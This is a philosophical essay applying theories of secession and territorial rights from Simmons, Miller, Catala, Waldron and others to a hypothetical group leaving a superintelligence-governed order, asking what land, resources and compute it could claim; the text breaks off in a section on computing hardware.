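# What Land and Resources Could a Group Take When Leaving an Order Governed by a Superintelligence?

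## What a departing group might claim

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any person or human institution at almost every task. In a superintelligence-governed order, such a system makes or enforces the main decisions. It might write the laws itself or carry out what an elected assembly decides. Either way, the power stations, factories and courts depend on it, and machines it designed and operates produce most of the wealth people live on. People in such an order could be rich and well treated, and some could still want to leave and govern themselves.

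A group that leaves, and has every right to, would need somewhere to live. It would probably also want energy, machinery and computing power, and perhaps a share of the sunlight and matter beyond Earth. The remaining order, meaning the superintelligence and the people who stay under its government, has claims to the same things. There seems to be no published work on exactly this dispute, but philosophers have written a good deal about secession, in which a region breaks away from a state, and about the rights that states claim over places. They had Quebec, Estonia and Crimea in mind, so any application to an AI is an inference from their views.

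### An example with numbers

In a hypothetical order of ten billion people, one million who all live in one district decide to leave. The district covers 30,000 km², roughly the size of Belgium. Earth has about 149 million km² of land, so an equal share for one ten-thousandth of humanity would be 14,900 km². The district is about twice that size, which gives the group three hectares per person instead of one and a half.

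A departing group might also claim some of the output, which is everything the order produces in a year. Suppose the world's output was 1 unit before the superintelligence and is now 1,000 units. The superintelligence could make 900 of those alone, and the other 100 depend on people taking part. Machines in the district make 10 units.

A claim to those 10 units is awkward to defend. They are ten times what the entire world used to produce, and they come from a district with 0.01% of the population. Dividing output equally by head would give the group only 0.1 unit. The residents may have had nothing to do with the machines, and the superintelligence may have chosen the site for its flat ground and cold river.

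### Why a right to leave is not a right to land

The conventional view of secession used to be that a group could have its own state if it was a "people" sufficiently distinct from the rest of the population, as the legal scholar Lea Brilmayer describes it in *Secession and the Two Types of Territorial Claims* (2015). Brilmayer had argued in 1991 that this view leaves out the land. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Secession* reports her argument that a seceding group does more than form a new association or refuse to obey the old government. It also takes part of the territory that an existing state claims, so a theory of secession has to explain how the group came to have a claim to that territory. A million people could therefore show that they are a united and distinct people without establishing any claim to the 30,000 km².

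Tomasi, in *Secession, Group Rights and the Grounds of Political Obligation*, a review of Allen Buchanan's 1991 book *Secession*, says the crucial point about secession is that, unlike emigration, it always involves a claim to territory. Emigrants cross a boundary, while secessionists stay where they are and move it. The remaining order could therefore grant the million their right to leave in full by letting them emigrate, without giving them any land.

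According to Tomasi, Brilmayer also held the stronger thesis that a group may secede only to put right a past wrong, as when the Baltic republics took back land that the Soviet Union had annexed. If that is correct, the group gets its district only if the order absorbed it unjustly, and people whose grandparents joined willingly can take their belongings but not the land. Buchanan thinks this condition is too strong. One of his cases is a group of Polish Jews who fought between 1941 and 1945 to hold a sanctuary in German-occupied Poland. Their claim to the land came from their need to escape extermination, not from any earlier title. That looks like a sound counterexample to the stronger thesis, but not to the weaker one that a seceding group needs some claim to a place, since the defenders acquired such a claim through their need. The case also gives little support to a departing group that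 nobody is threatening.

Choice theorists, the philosophers most supportive of secession, would let any territorially concentrated majority secede if its new state would be viable and would respect human rights. Catala, in *Secession and Annexation* (2015), sympathises with them but argues that they have skipped the question of land. In her example, the whole population of Vermont moves to Death Valley and then votes to take it out of the United States. The Vermonters have every right to live there, but it is hard to believe they may take the land with them when they secede. Christopher Wellman, a leading choice theorist, compares a group's liberty to form a state with a person's liberty to drive, which depends on being able to do it safely. Catala replies that being able to drive a car well doesn't give a person ownership of it.

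The same reply applies to a superintelligence that claims land because it governs well, though Catala does not discuss one. She points out that if governing well were enough for title, a benevolent annexer would be entitled to any country it could run decently, a result that choice theorists themselves reject. A superintelligence could presumably run almost any place better than the people living there. If competence were enough, it would have title to the whole Earth, and no group could ever leave with any of it.

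Wellman also compares secession to divorce. A rich spouse can divorce a poorer one, though the difference in wealth affects the terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that a court can make a divorced spouse keep paying, whereas no comparable body stands over two states. A superintelligence would be strong enough to enforce any settlement, but it would also be the richer of the two parties.

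Wellman does set one limit on what secessionists may take, which is that both the new state and the old one must be able to function afterwards. This limit matters between ordinary countries, since a region with most of the oil might ruin the rest by leaving. In the example, it rules out very little. If the order lost every machine in the district, it would still have about 990 of its 1,000 units. If the world before the superintelligence had a similar population, the group could live as people did then on about a ten-thousandth of a unit. Any share from a ten-thousandth of a unit to ten units passes the test, so another principle is needed to decide the group's share.

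### Land, property and territory

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Territorial Rights and Territorial Justice* distinguishes land from territory, though in everyday speech they mean much the same thing. Land is the part of the Earth's surface that water does not cover. Territory is the area where a political body has jurisdiction, the right to make and enforce law, and it usually extends out to sea, down into the ground and up into the air.

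Property is a bundle of rights over a thing, such as the rights to use it, sell it and keep others off it, and different people can hold different rights in the bundle. A Norwegian who buys an Italian vineyard owns land in Italy, but the vineyard stays under Italian law. By contrast, Van der Vossen's *Locke on Territorial Rights* says a state has a territorial right over an area if it alone may make and enforce law over people's actions and possessions there, *because* they are there. Jurisdiction can also cover what nobody owns. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke thought the sea was common to all mankind, since nobody could improve it by labour. But Van der Vossen notes that the consensus of Locke's time allowed rulers jurisdiction over their coastal waters, and that Locke gave no sign of disagreeing.

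Philosophers dispute whether property or jurisdiction comes first. Followers of Locke, on the usual reading of him, start with property, and say that owners found a state and bring their land into it. Most others start with jurisdiction, because on their view the law determines who can own what. If jurisdiction comes first, the deeds to every house and machine in the district are products of a legal system that the superintelligence runs, and they can't settle a dispute in which the superintelligence is a party. If property comes first, the deeds may have some force independent of that system, provided people acquired the land fairly before the order existed.

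Territorial rights also come as a bundle. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Territorial rights* (2017) divides them into jurisdiction, control of the natural resources in the territory, and control of its borders. A longer list by the philosopher A. John Simmons, whom van der Vossen quotes, also includes a right to tax and regulate private property and a right to limit or prohibit the "dismemberment" of the state's territory, which would conflict directly with a departing group's claim to land.

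A group can make its own laws without controlling its borders or its natural resources. Members of the European Union make much of their own law, but those in the Schengen area have no border checks with one another. Canadian provinces run their own schools, hospitals and roads and control their natural resources, also without border controls between them. Alberta and Saskatchewan made their own laws after becoming provinces in 1905, but the federal government kept their public lands and minerals for the next twenty-five years.

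Whether the parts of sovereignty *should* go together is a separate question. Armstrong's *Against 'Permanent Sovereignty' over Natural Resources* examines the doctrine under which states appear to have both jurisdiction over the resources in their territory and ownership of them. Armstrong finds even the best defences of it insufficient, including that a nation has improved its resources, is attached to them, or needs them to carry out the functions of a state. If he is right, a group could win the district and still have to argue separately for the copper under it. A settlement could then divide sovereignty instead of granting all or none of it. The group might make all the law in the district while the copper stays in common ownership and anyone may cross the border. Or the remaining order might police the border, say to keep dangerous technology from passing either way, and leave everything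 inside to the group.

### What a theory of territory has to answer

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on territory, a theory that could settle territorial claims must identify who holds the right to a territory, what value justifies that right, and why it applies to that particular place.

Territorial rights are usually attributed to a nation, a people or a state. A superintelligence is none of these, though it may do a state's work. Buchanan regards the state as merely the agent of the people who live on the land. By extension, the superintelligence would hold no territory in its own name, and the dispute would be between the one million people leaving and the other 9.999 billion. Catala points out that Buchanan's principle has two readings. If each part of the territory belongs to the people who occupy that part, the group owns its district. If all of the territory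 belongs to all of the people together, the group owns a ten-thousandth share of the whole but no part of it outright.

The main values that might justify a group's claim to territory are peace and stability, justice, and self-determination, meaning a group's control over its own political life. The value that justifies the claim also limits its size. If the claim rests on self-determination, the group can ask only for what self-government requires, and it is far from obvious that self-government requires ten times the world's old output.

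Most theories have more trouble justifying a claim to a particular place. Immanuel Kant argued that people who live side by side need a common authority to settle their rights justly. That is a strong argument for having states, but it doesn't determine which valley belongs to which state. The problem gets worse if a superintelligence dispenses justice everywhere, because justice then no longer gives any reason to draw a border around one district.

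In Catala's own account, the holder of the claim is a group whose members have long cooperated in social and political life, the value is self-determination, and the place is wherever that cooperation grew up. She suggests a minimum of three or four generations, which excludes the Vermonters in Death Valley and would also exclude a million people who met online last year and moved to the district together. A community whose affairs a superintelligence has managed for a century is a harder case for her view, and one she had no reason to consider. Its members have lived side by side, but it is less clear whether they have cooperated politically or have only been well looked after by the same superintelligence.

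Three of the theories still to come (David Miller's, Anna Stilz's and Cara Nine's) give other answers, and Simmons's begins from property.

### Four kinds of asset

People hold different kinds of land and resources on very different grounds. Divorce law already recognizes this. Under community property, which Catala applies to secession, spouses keep what they brought to the marriage and divide what they acquired during it. For a group leaving a superintelligence, it helps to sort the assets a little more finely.

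*Inhabited land* is the ground under people's homes, fields and streets. The group has its strongest claim to this land because its members have already built their lives around it. Its extent is debatable. The district has about 33 people per km², half the average for the order, so much of the district may be forest or bare rock that no one in the group has ever used.

*What the superintelligence built on that land* includes dams, reactors and automatic factories, and in the example it accounts for much of the 10 units. The group didn't build these things, but it can't easily take the land without them. Someone has to remove them, pay for them, share them or give them up. Catala's account doesn't resolve this. She says that even when a group has a valid claim to territory, fair terms over economic and natural resources still have to be settled.

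*Movable goods and compute* raise the opposite problem, since they can go anywhere. Compute means the chips, power and data centres that run AI systems, or the processing they supply. Chips are easier to move than data centres, but processing can reach the district by cable from another continent. The group might therefore receive compute as a yearly service and own no hardware, though it would then depend on the order it had just left. A machine's location seems a poor guide to who should have it, because the superintelligence could have moved it just before the vote.

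*Resources nobody has used* range from ore deep under the district to asteroids and the light of other stars. No one has improved them or lives on them, so it is natural to think that each person or group may hold a fair share, and no more than that while others also have claims. The closest precedent is the argument over the oceans. In 1609 the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius argued that no state could own the sea, partly because nobody could put fixed boundaries around it. John Selden answered in 1635 that geographical coordinates could fix such boundaries. A superintelligence could chart every asteroid in the solar system far more precisely than Selden had in mind. The charts would mark the boundaries between holdings, but the million people leaving could still ask why the order that drew those boundaries should own all the holdings.

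## Claims from labour and consent: Simmons

A. John Simmons, like other followers of Locke, derives a state's territorial rights from property rights. In *Boundaries of Authority* (2016), he concludes that many of modern states' territorial claims have no moral justification. Like Catala, he denies that governing a place well is enough to gain a right to it. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews retells his example in which the United States moves its border several miles into Mexico, makes the residents citizens and treats them fairly. Most people think the Mexicans would still have an important complaint, because nobody asked for their consent.

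### From acorns to a state

In *Two Treatises of Government*, Locke supposes that God gave the world to mankind in common. Someone who gathers acorns in a wood makes them his own by the work of gathering. He needs nobody's permission, since he would starve if he had to wait for all mankind to consent. In the same way, he owns the land he tills and plants, but only as much as he can use the product of.

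Simmons reads "labour" as making a thing part of one's purposive activities, the aims and projects that a person pursues. He doesn't take literally the idea that a farmer's labour stays in the field, because the farmer could then hardly sell the field without handing over some of his labour too. Miller explains in *Lockeans versus Nationalists on Territorial Rights* that Simmons justifies property by people's interest in governing their own lives. Most projects need physical things, so a person who can't control any can't carry out many projects.

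In Locke's account, landowners without a government have no settled law, no impartial judge and often no way of enforcing a judgment. So they agree to form a government, and each places his land under its jurisdiction. The state's territory is then the land of the people who consented, plus some land they hold in common.

The order's claim to the district therefore depends on the district's history. If the superintelligence took over and no landowner there ever agreed to its rule, then on Simmons's view the order would have no territorial rights in the district, and the million could immediately found a state on their own land. The case is harder if all the landowners of the time willingly agreed to the superintelligence's government and their grandchildren now want to leave.

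### Heirs, buyers and holdouts

Locke thought that a father can't consent on behalf of his son but can attach a condition to his land, since the land is his to dispose of. A son who wants the farm has to take it on the terms his father held it, which include obeying the government, and so does a buyer. Simmons follows Locke here, according to Miller. Without this rule, every sale or inheritance would release land from the state, which would have little territory left after a couple of generations.

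Locke concluded from this that people who are subject to a government only because they hold land under it may leave and start a new commonwealth, but they must first give up the land and find a place that is free and unpossessed. Those who have expressly consented can't normally leave even on those terms. These rules don't help the million, because the grandchildren could leave but couldn't take the district with them. There may also be no unpossessed place left on Earth for them to go to.

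Simmons is more lenient, though only in a footnote near the end of his book. He says that people have to reaffirm their consent periodically, and that secession may be permissible once it lapses, provided there are "no newly trapped minorities or individuals" in the territory that leaves. A trapped minority is a group living in a state it doesn't want to be governed by. Miller asks who decides that consent has lapsed, and whether a single majority vote is enough to show it. He also points out that the word "individuals" gives a veto to anyone who won't consent, move or sell.

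In the example, everyone in the district wants to leave, so nobody is trapped. But if one family of four changed its mind, it could stop the other 999,996 people from leaving. The remaining order could bring this about without force, because it is rich enough to offer one family almost anything to stay loyal.

The group might get round the veto by leaving that family's house under the superintelligence's law, as an enclave inside the new state. The family would not be trapped, but the new state would have a hole in its territory. This is an old problem for Locke's theory, because anyone who refuses to join leaves such a hole. Fritz (2026), in *Locke(D) In A Dilemma*, argues that the problem is fatal, because a government with a patchwork territory can hardly protect anyone's life, liberty or property, and filling in the gaps means ruling people who never consented. The practical half of this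 dilemma might not affect a superintelligence, which could perhaps police ten thousand scattered houses as easily as one city, but the new state would have to manage without its help.

Spafford argues that ownership is a kind of authority, so anyone who thinks authority requires consent must think ownership requires it too. He concludes that nobody owns natural resources, because nobody has ever consented to other people owning them. A Lockean has to explain why a farmer can impose a duty on billions of strangers by ploughing a field, when a government can't impose one on the farmer by governing him well. Locke's explanation depends heavily on the farmer leaving plenty of land for the strangers.

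### What people use, and how much they may hold

Locke set two limits on property. People may take only as much as they can use before it spoils, and their taking does no harm as long as they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Nobody can complain, he says, if a man takes a long drink from a river. But if a man fences a meadow and lets the grass rot, the meadow still counts as waste and anyone else may take it.

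In Simmons's version of the two limits, people own only what they have made part of their projects, and they may hold no more than a fair share of the Earth. The fair share is a right to an opportunity to acquire property, not a piece of property itself. Someone who has not yet used anything owns nothing, but other people must leave enough for that person to take their share.

States normally claim much more than Simmons's theory would allow. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he lets citizens control resources that are essential to their projects and ways of life, but not resources they value only as a source of wealth, such as oil and subsurface minerals, or resources they don't use. On his account, a state may keep foreigners out of its airspace and coastal waters only as far as it must to carry out duties such as national defence.

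Oil seems to be left out because nobody builds their life around a particular reservoir two kilometres down. Its owners would carry on as before if they were given an equal sum of money instead, whereas people who have fished the same bay for generations would not. The value of the copper under the million's district therefore gives neither them nor the remaining order a claim to it. Miller notes that Simmons considers this gap in the usual rights of states a virtue of his theory.

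By the same reasoning, an untouched star apparently belongs to nobody. The order can't acquire it by charting it. Either side could start using it, though the order would have an enormous head start. It isn't obvious when use begins. Locke says that a hunter still chasing a hare has begun to make it his property through the labour of finding and pursuing it. A probe still forty years from its star seems a little like that hunter. If launching a probe is enough, a superintelligence that sent one towards every star in reach would have begun to acquire them all, and only the fair-share limit would restrict its claim.

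Use-based theories deal poorly with people who want to keep things by leaving them alone. An essay published by Liberty Fund gives Levy's objection that if whatever lies outside anyone's activities is open to all, nobody can set natural resources aside for preservation. The million might want a third of their district to stay wild, and the order might want to keep whole galaxies untouched for people who will live a billion years from now. A Lockean could call preservation a project too, but then fencing off almost anything would count as using it.

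### When machines do the work

Locke thought that labour accounts for nearly all the value of land. He attributed nine tenths of the earth's useful products to labour, then raised the figure to ninety-nine hundredths. He estimated that an uncultivated acre in America yielded less than a thousandth of the benefit of an equally fertile acre of wheat in England. He also said that God gave the world to "the industrious and rational". If title goes to whoever is most industrious and adds most of the value, the superintelligence has a better claim to the district than anyone who lives there.

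Simmons reaches a different result because he looks at whose projects a thing belongs to. A couple who have never had a job can still build their lives around a house, a garden and a stretch of river bank. Residents of a fully automated economy could own a good deal of land in this way. It is less clear that the superintelligence could own anything. For Simmons, property serves personal self-government, so the superintelligence would need a life of its own to govern. If it has none, its work gives it no title, and any title would have to belong to the people it was working for, much as Locke credited a master with the turf his servant had cut.

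The automatic factories fit the theory worst. The residents may depend on them for everything without having made them part of any project, just as people who drink tap water don't come to own the waterworks. *Beyond Frontier Town* (Nieswandt 2019) argues that Kant's defence of property in the means of life does not extend to company shares, because concentrated capital has very different effects on the distribution of wealth. Likewise, both the group and the order would need a further argument to get from a farmer's claim to the land he ploughs to their own claim to a power station.

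Even residents who clearly own their land shouldn't lose it just because the superintelligence could use it more productively. An essay published by Liberty Fund (2021) gives two reasons why productivity is a bad test of ownership. When people first take up land, nobody can know which use will prove most productive, because that depends on later inventions. And if owners could later lose their land for producing too little, every title would be uncertain and few people would invest. A superintelligence might be able to predict the inventions, but it would make titles even less certain, because it could outproduce the human owner of practically anything.

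The order has a better Lockean argument. Locke says that a man who encloses ten acres and farms them well gives ninety acres to mankind, since he would otherwise have needed a hundred wild ones. An order that has multiplied the world's output by a thousand could argue that it has left everybody far more than enough, however much land it holds. That is a decent argument while the million are still members. On Miller's reading, Locke assumed that once money has allowed some people to build up large holdings, those who can no longer get land are compensated by the living they can make in a commercial economy. Miller adds that this reasoning works within a state but not between states. A group that leaves the superintelligence's economy may lose that compensation. If so, its claim to land of its own ought to revive, unless the order keeps trading with it on good terms.

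### Whether idle land stays owned

Miller thinks property of Simmons's kind is too weak to hold a territory together. In a 1992 book, Simmons wrote that people own only what they continue to use in their projects, and that anything lying unused returns to the common stock. So if Peter loses interest in a field and Jane starts to build her life around it, Miller can't see why Jane shouldn't eventually own it. Simmons now says that the first person to make a thing part of a project marks it as theirs, and that it stays theirs until they deliberately abandon it. Miller asks what makes this more than a convention, like the one that lets a holidaymaker reserve a sun lounger all day with a towel.

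A state can pass laws that protect idle owners, but Miller argues that those laws bind only the people who agreed to the state. Outsiders have to respect only the weaker natural right, so they could move onto neglected land, work it and refuse to join. The citizens would therefore have to keep working their land to keep their country's territory.

Simmons replied in *Rights and territories* (2019) that property based on labour is "both stronger and more enduring" than Miller suggests. This reply has some merit, because people can't plan their lives around a field if they lose it whenever they turn to something else. A right that exists to protect projects therefore has to last through some years of neglect, though it is harder to see why it should last through a century.

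The dispute matters more to the million than it would to an ordinary new state. Once they leave, the superintelligence becomes an outsider that could start using every idle hectare in the district within a week. If Miller is right about what Simmons's principles imply, they could lose land about as fast as they stopped using it. If title instead lasts until an owner abandons it, they are much safer, and some of them may own more than they now use. A family that let machines take over its farm fifty years ago has stopped farming, but it hasn't obviously abandoned the farm. Neither view helps the group claim forest that none of them has ever used, because they never had title to it.

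### Whether rebuilding cancels an old claim

Suppose the order took the district unjustly, then levelled the old farms and built something far more productive. Waldron (2004), in *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis*, argues that a change in circumstances can end an injustice even though nobody has put it right. In his example, several groups on a dry plain each have a waterhole, and while there are enough to go round, each group may keep the others away from its own. One group, out of greed, unjustly forces its way into a neighbour's waterhole. Then every waterhole in the east of the plain dries up except the one that the intruders have invaded. Justice now requires its owners to share it with everyone nearby, including the intruders, so the intruders' presence is no longer unjust.

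Waldron developed the idea for New Zealand, where the British Crown acquired most of the South Island from the Ngāi Tahu, a Maori tribe, for a little over £14,750, in repeated breach of a treaty. The country's population has since grown about twentyfold, and new methods of farming, mining and fishing have transformed what the land yields. Waldron accepts that apologies and at least symbolic compensation may be due, but he does not find it credible that justice still requires anything like the distribution of land it required when Europeans first arrived.

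Simmons rejects supersession. He holds that rights to land pass down family lines and survive any number of unjust transfers, though other people's interests may sometimes override them and changed circumstances may shrink them. Like Waldron, he would make the owners of the last waterhole share it. His reason is that their fair share has become smaller. He thinks the owners still have a claim to part of that particular place, whereas Waldron thinks the old claim may have gone completely.

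The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects to Simmons's principles using the case of Mercia, an English kingdom that Vikings conquered and settled more than a thousand years ago. Under those principles, an amateur genealogist who proved his Mercian descent would still be owed something, perhaps a symbolic share of the land or an apology, even if he were doing well elsewhere and did not want to go back. That result is strange, but the objection is weaker against people who still live in the district and want to govern it.

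Rebuilding by a superintelligence looks like a weak ground for supersession on its own. Waldron does include new technology and higher productivity among the changes in New Zealand. But Christie, in *Supersession of Indigenous Understandings of Justice and Morals*, quotes Waldron's caveat from his original 1992 paper that everything depends on which circumstances are morally significant. In the waterhole case, the significant fact is that people will go thirsty. A superintelligence that makes everyone rich creates the opposite situation. The remaining order could hand back the district and build the same factories somewhere else, losing perhaps one per cent of its output while it did so. The case for supersession would be much stronger if the order had also moved in half a million people from elsewhere, whose children had grown up in the district and had no other home.

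That possibility makes an old objection to Waldron more serious, that his view rewards anyone who can keep an injustice going long enough. Waldron answers that an unjust act should be stopped or reversed while it is still unjust, and that the prospect of supersession is no excuse for waiting. He also says that the relevant changes can happen quickly, since a drought can come in a single year. His answer has some force between human settlers and human governments, because somebody might stop the injustice. But it is hard to think who would stop a superintelligence that could rebuild and resettle a district in a few months.

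### Half the district

The group's district covers 30,000 km², and an equal share would be 14,900 km². Whether the group has to give up the excess depends first on how much of the district its members use. If their homes, farms, roads and parks take up 6,000 km², they own only that much, which is well under an equal share. The rest is not theirs to give up, but they could bring another 8,900 km² of it into use before they reached an equal share.

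If they do use all 30,000 km², perhaps as ranchers, the answer depends on what "fair share" means. Miller says that Simmons is not very explicit about this, but that in his earlier work he took Locke to require equality, so that each person may take land only if others can have land that is just as productive. On that reading the ranchers have to give up 15,100 km², or rather more if their pasture is better than the average for the world's 149 million km², which include Antarctica and the Sahara. That would give everyone in the remaining order about one and a half square metres each. Although it seems petty to insist on that, three hectares a head is not an allowance that everyone could have, because fewer than five billion people could take it before the land ran out.

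People can give up land in this way without having to leave. Simmons discusses castaways who divide an island between them and then have to make room for newcomers. He thinks the original owners should normally reduce their holdings rather than pool everything. The ranchers would keep their towns and nearer pastures but lose the outer ones.

"Fair share" could also mean enough land and resources for a minimally decent life. The ranchers could then keep all 30,000 km², since everyone in the remaining order would still have enough. But this reading favours whoever already holds the land. If the group's members had been scattered across the world and had no district, the order could keep nearly the whole planet and offer them a few hundred square kilometres of good soil. Miller imagines two people on an island, one of whom takes most of the productive land. Even if the other has enough to live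 on, the first still has to explain what entitles him to the larger part.

A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a problem for equal shares. A nomad in the hills of Burma uses far more space than someone in Tokyo, and his way of life depends on it. If fair shares must be equal, the nomads must give up territory or let people from Tokyo move in, even though the people in Tokyo would have no use for their share of the hills. This suggests that a fair share should depend partly on how people live, which would help the ranchers. But it would also help anyone with large plans, especially a superintelligence, whose plans would probably be the largest.

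An equal share also changes with the number of people. If the remaining order grew until there were twenty billion people in the world, the share for a million would fall from 14,900 to 7,450 km², and Simmons accepts that changes in circumstances can alter what a fair share is. Miller objects that governments have considerable influence over population growth, and that a state which lets its population rise shouldn't be able to make its neighbours bear the consequences. He makes an exception for people whose land has become uninhabitable through pollution or rising seas that they did not cause. A superintelligence would probably have far more influence over population than any government Miller had in mind, which makes his objection stronger here. The million would be wise to secure an agreement that their share will always be based on the world's population on the day they leave.

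## Claims from attachment to a homeland: Miller

David Miller, a political theorist at Oxford, agrees with Simmons that a claim to territory depends on its history and not only on who governs it well today. But he thinks Simmons looks at the wrong history. Miller sees territory as collective, so he looks at how a whole group came to be tied to its land, regardless of who owned each farm. If he is right, the forest that none of the million has ever used could still be theirs, because land can be part of a group's homeland even if it isn't part of anyone's farm.

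### How land becomes a homeland

Suppose the million's ancestors settled in a river valley six hundred years ago and stayed. They drained a malarial swamp, dug wells and terraced the hills. This gave the land material value, which outsiders can also recognise, because a drained field grows more than a swamp. They also buried their dead on one hill and put up a monument at the ford where they once turned back an invasion. These places have symbolic value for the million, though perhaps for nobody else. According to Miller, either kind of value can give a group a strong claim to stay on its land and control how it is used.

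That is not yet a right to make the valley's laws, and the argument for that further right is about security. The valley's people can keep farming the old swamp only if nobody floods it again, and they can keep the burial hill only if whoever plans the roads goes round it. Armstrong quotes Miller as saying that a group's enjoyment of the value it has created "will always be insecure" unless institutions that represent the group control the territory. So the group needs jurisdiction to keep what it already has a claim to.

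This step is weaker against a superintelligence than against an ordinary state. A superintelligence could look after the drains and the graves forever, probably better than the valley's own government would. The people would be relying on its goodwill, but they would still be relying on it after they left, because a state of one million could hardly stop a superintelligence that wanted to flood the valley. Jurisdiction would give them a valuable right to decide what happens to the old swamp, but not the security it was supposed to provide.

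The theory does better on conquest. Like Catala and Simmons, Miller can deny that a conqueror gains title by governing well, because on his view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the tie between a group and its land exists before any government does.

### Who counts as a nation

In a 1995 definition quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Miller describes a nation as a community with shared beliefs and mutual commitments, a long history, an active character, a connection to a particular territory, and a public culture that distinguishes it from others. Simmons doubts that modern nations have any such distinctive public culture. He thinks liberal societies all have much the same one, consisting of human rights and democratic procedures.

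Miller replies that Simmons overlooks much of what members of a nation share. The French and the Americans both believe in democracy, but they mean different things by it. Members of each nation also share a story about how it came into being and what it is responsible for, and a rough working agreement about how much to spend on such things as sports arenas, old buildings and the arts. Vegans and meat-eaters can share all of this while disagreeing about how to live.

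A century of management by a superintelligence raises the same problem here as it did for Catala's account. The valley's people might still be a nation with a long history, but hardly an active one. The campaign to leave may be their best evidence that they are still active, since they organised it together.

Critics also worry that if certain features define a nation, people who lack them end up at its margins. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Miller answers that members of a nation are like members of a family, who resemble one another without all having the same nose. The entry questions whether this is consistent with his account of value in land, which may require members to share some features after all. For example, a family that moved to the valley thirty years ago has no graves on the burial hill. Miller says that individuals gain whatever territorial rights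 they have "through our tribes", so the newcomers share in the claim only if the others accept them as members. He would give everyone entrenched rights, including rights to own property, which would protect the family's house but not its standing as one of the families to whom the valley belongs.

The opposite complaint is that the theory covers too many groups, because neighbourhoods also mix their culture with a place. Miller partly welcomes this breadth, and extends the argument to indigenous peoples and other small, concentrated groups with a strong interest in controlling the land they occupy. The million could therefore qualify without being a nation in the usual sense. Not every neighbourhood could secede, however, because Miller attaches conditions to secession.

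### What secessionists have to show

Miller treats secession as one remedy among several. He prefers self-government within the state where people feel they belong to both the larger nation and their own region. In *Secession and the Principle of Nationality*, Miller (1996) contrasts Catalans, most of whom then described themselves as some mixture of Spanish and Catalan, with Kurds in Turkey, who more or less had to choose between being Kurdish and being Turkish. Secession may be the best option where two groups are actively hostile. Two nations can also separate by consent, as Norway and Sweden did in 1905, in which case it hardly matters how well they get on.

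If the other side objects, the secessionists must show that they have a stronger claim to the land than those who now hold it. Their relationship to the land must be special and separable from that of the wider group they are leaving. They must be able to form an independent political unit. It must also be possible to draw a border that gives both states genuine self-determination and creates no trapped minorities who are worse off than the present one.

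Separability is probably the hardest of these tests for the million to pass. People who live in a suburb can love it, but its history is part of the city's. The valley passes if its hill and ford belong to a history that the rest of the world doesn't share. A district that the order laid out eighty years ago for people from everywhere would probably fail, even if its residents are fond of it.

The requirement of a workable territory is easier to meet. The remaining order would lose about 0.02% of the world's land. But the million might not really govern themselves if the order kept the sluices upstream, so the border might have to include the sluices, or the two sides might have to run them jointly. A single family that wanted to stay in the order could block the secession under Simmons's footnote, but presumably not under Miller's account, because Miller asks only that the problem of trapped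 minorities not return in a more virulent form.

The requirement that a group be able to form an independent unit is a less reliable filter than it used to be. Two hundred households can't staff a hospital and a court of appeal. If machines could staff both, the residents of a single street might meet this requirement, and the only remaining obstacle to their claim would be the requirement of a special and separable tie.

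### A homeland that the superintelligence has rebuilt

Suppose that sixty years ago the order levelled the valley's terraces and covered the old swamp with automatic factories, but left the burial hill and the ford alone. The ancestors' improvements have mostly gone, and nearly all of the land's material value now comes from the superintelligence. The symbolic value has survived, because the battle still happened at that ford. Either kind of value is enough for Miller, so the group keeps a claim to the valley, but it is harder to say how far that claim extends. The ancestors farmed the whole valley floor for six centuries, whereas the graves and the monument cover a few hectares. To claim the whole valley, the group would have to show that the valley as a whole matters to it, perhaps because its songs and stories are about the river.

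The order might answer that it has acquired its own claim by transforming the place. *Secession and the Principle of Nationality* bases title to land on "the occupation and transformation of territory", and accepts that a newcomer's claim grows with time until it exceeds that of the original inhabitants. Miller admits that this sounds uncomfortably like "might makes right". But the order has only transformed the valley, without its own people moving in or the valley's people moving out. Factories that run themselves look more like a railway built by a foreign company than the start of a new homeland.

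If the order had also moved in half a million settlers, their children would be attached to the land too. Miller regards such cases as a conflict of rights between two groups with the same kind of claim. He sees no reason why the first possessor should always win, since the present occupants are probably innocent of what their ancestors did, although they may owe compensation. Nobody now thinks England belongs to the Anglo-Saxons, because they and the Normans long ago became one people. An original group that has kept its identity and remains on its land, like the Scots or the German-speakers of South Tyrol, should at least govern itself within the larger state.

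Some places are hard to sort this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Jerusalem, and says Miller seems to think that comparing the claims will settle most disputes, with shared sovereignty for some of the rest. Miller discusses one such case in *Debatable lands* (2014). The valley could become another. If engineers first switched on the superintelligence there, billions of people might see the site as the place where their age began. Comparing the sizes of the two groups would be an odd way to settle the matter, because they need different things. Armstrong gives the example of a Canadian Hindu who wants to worship at the Ganges and needs access to the river, not the power to govern India. A right to visit would likewise satisfy most of the pilgrims, while the valley's people need to live there.

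### Believers without a homeland

Suppose a different million people, scattered across the world, share a conviction that human beings should run their own affairs. They met online ten years ago and have never lived in the same place. Miller discusses a religious minority that nobody conquered and that gradually becomes alienated from the majority, but he has in mind a minority that already occupies part of the country. However strong their conviction, the scattered believers have no shared place to be attached to.

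Miller still gives each person a right of exit, "taking their moveable assets with them", but no right to withdraw land from the state and draw a new boundary round it. A believer who owns a farm could presumably sell it and take the money, but she can't declare the farm independent, even if her family has owned it for two centuries, because the territory belongs to the group as a whole.

Like Locke's rule for people who leave, Miller's theory assumes that there is somewhere else to go. If the order covers the whole Earth, the theory doesn't oblige it to find the emigrants any land. They would have to buy land, ask for it as a gift, or rely on a different theory, such as one that gives everyone a fair share of the Earth.

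Once they had land, though, they would slowly acquire the kind of claim they had lacked at the start if they built towns, buried their dead and raised their grandchildren there. An order that wanted the land back should therefore be wary of offering a hundred-year lease, because the group might have such a claim by the time the lease ended.

### Chips and stars

The movable-assets rule lets people take what they own, such as a family's household robots and computers. It doesn't entitle them to a share of common property, so the million would need another argument to claim part of the order's compute.

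Attachment seems unlikely to support a claim to computing hardware. Armstrong (2013), in *Justice, Attachment and Natural Resources*, grounds attachment claims in people's life plans, and requires that the plan depend on a specific thing that nothing else could replace without loss. Chips are highly replaceable. Even if a community had grown close to a particular AI system, or kept all its records in one data centre, it could normally copy the system or the records to other hardware.

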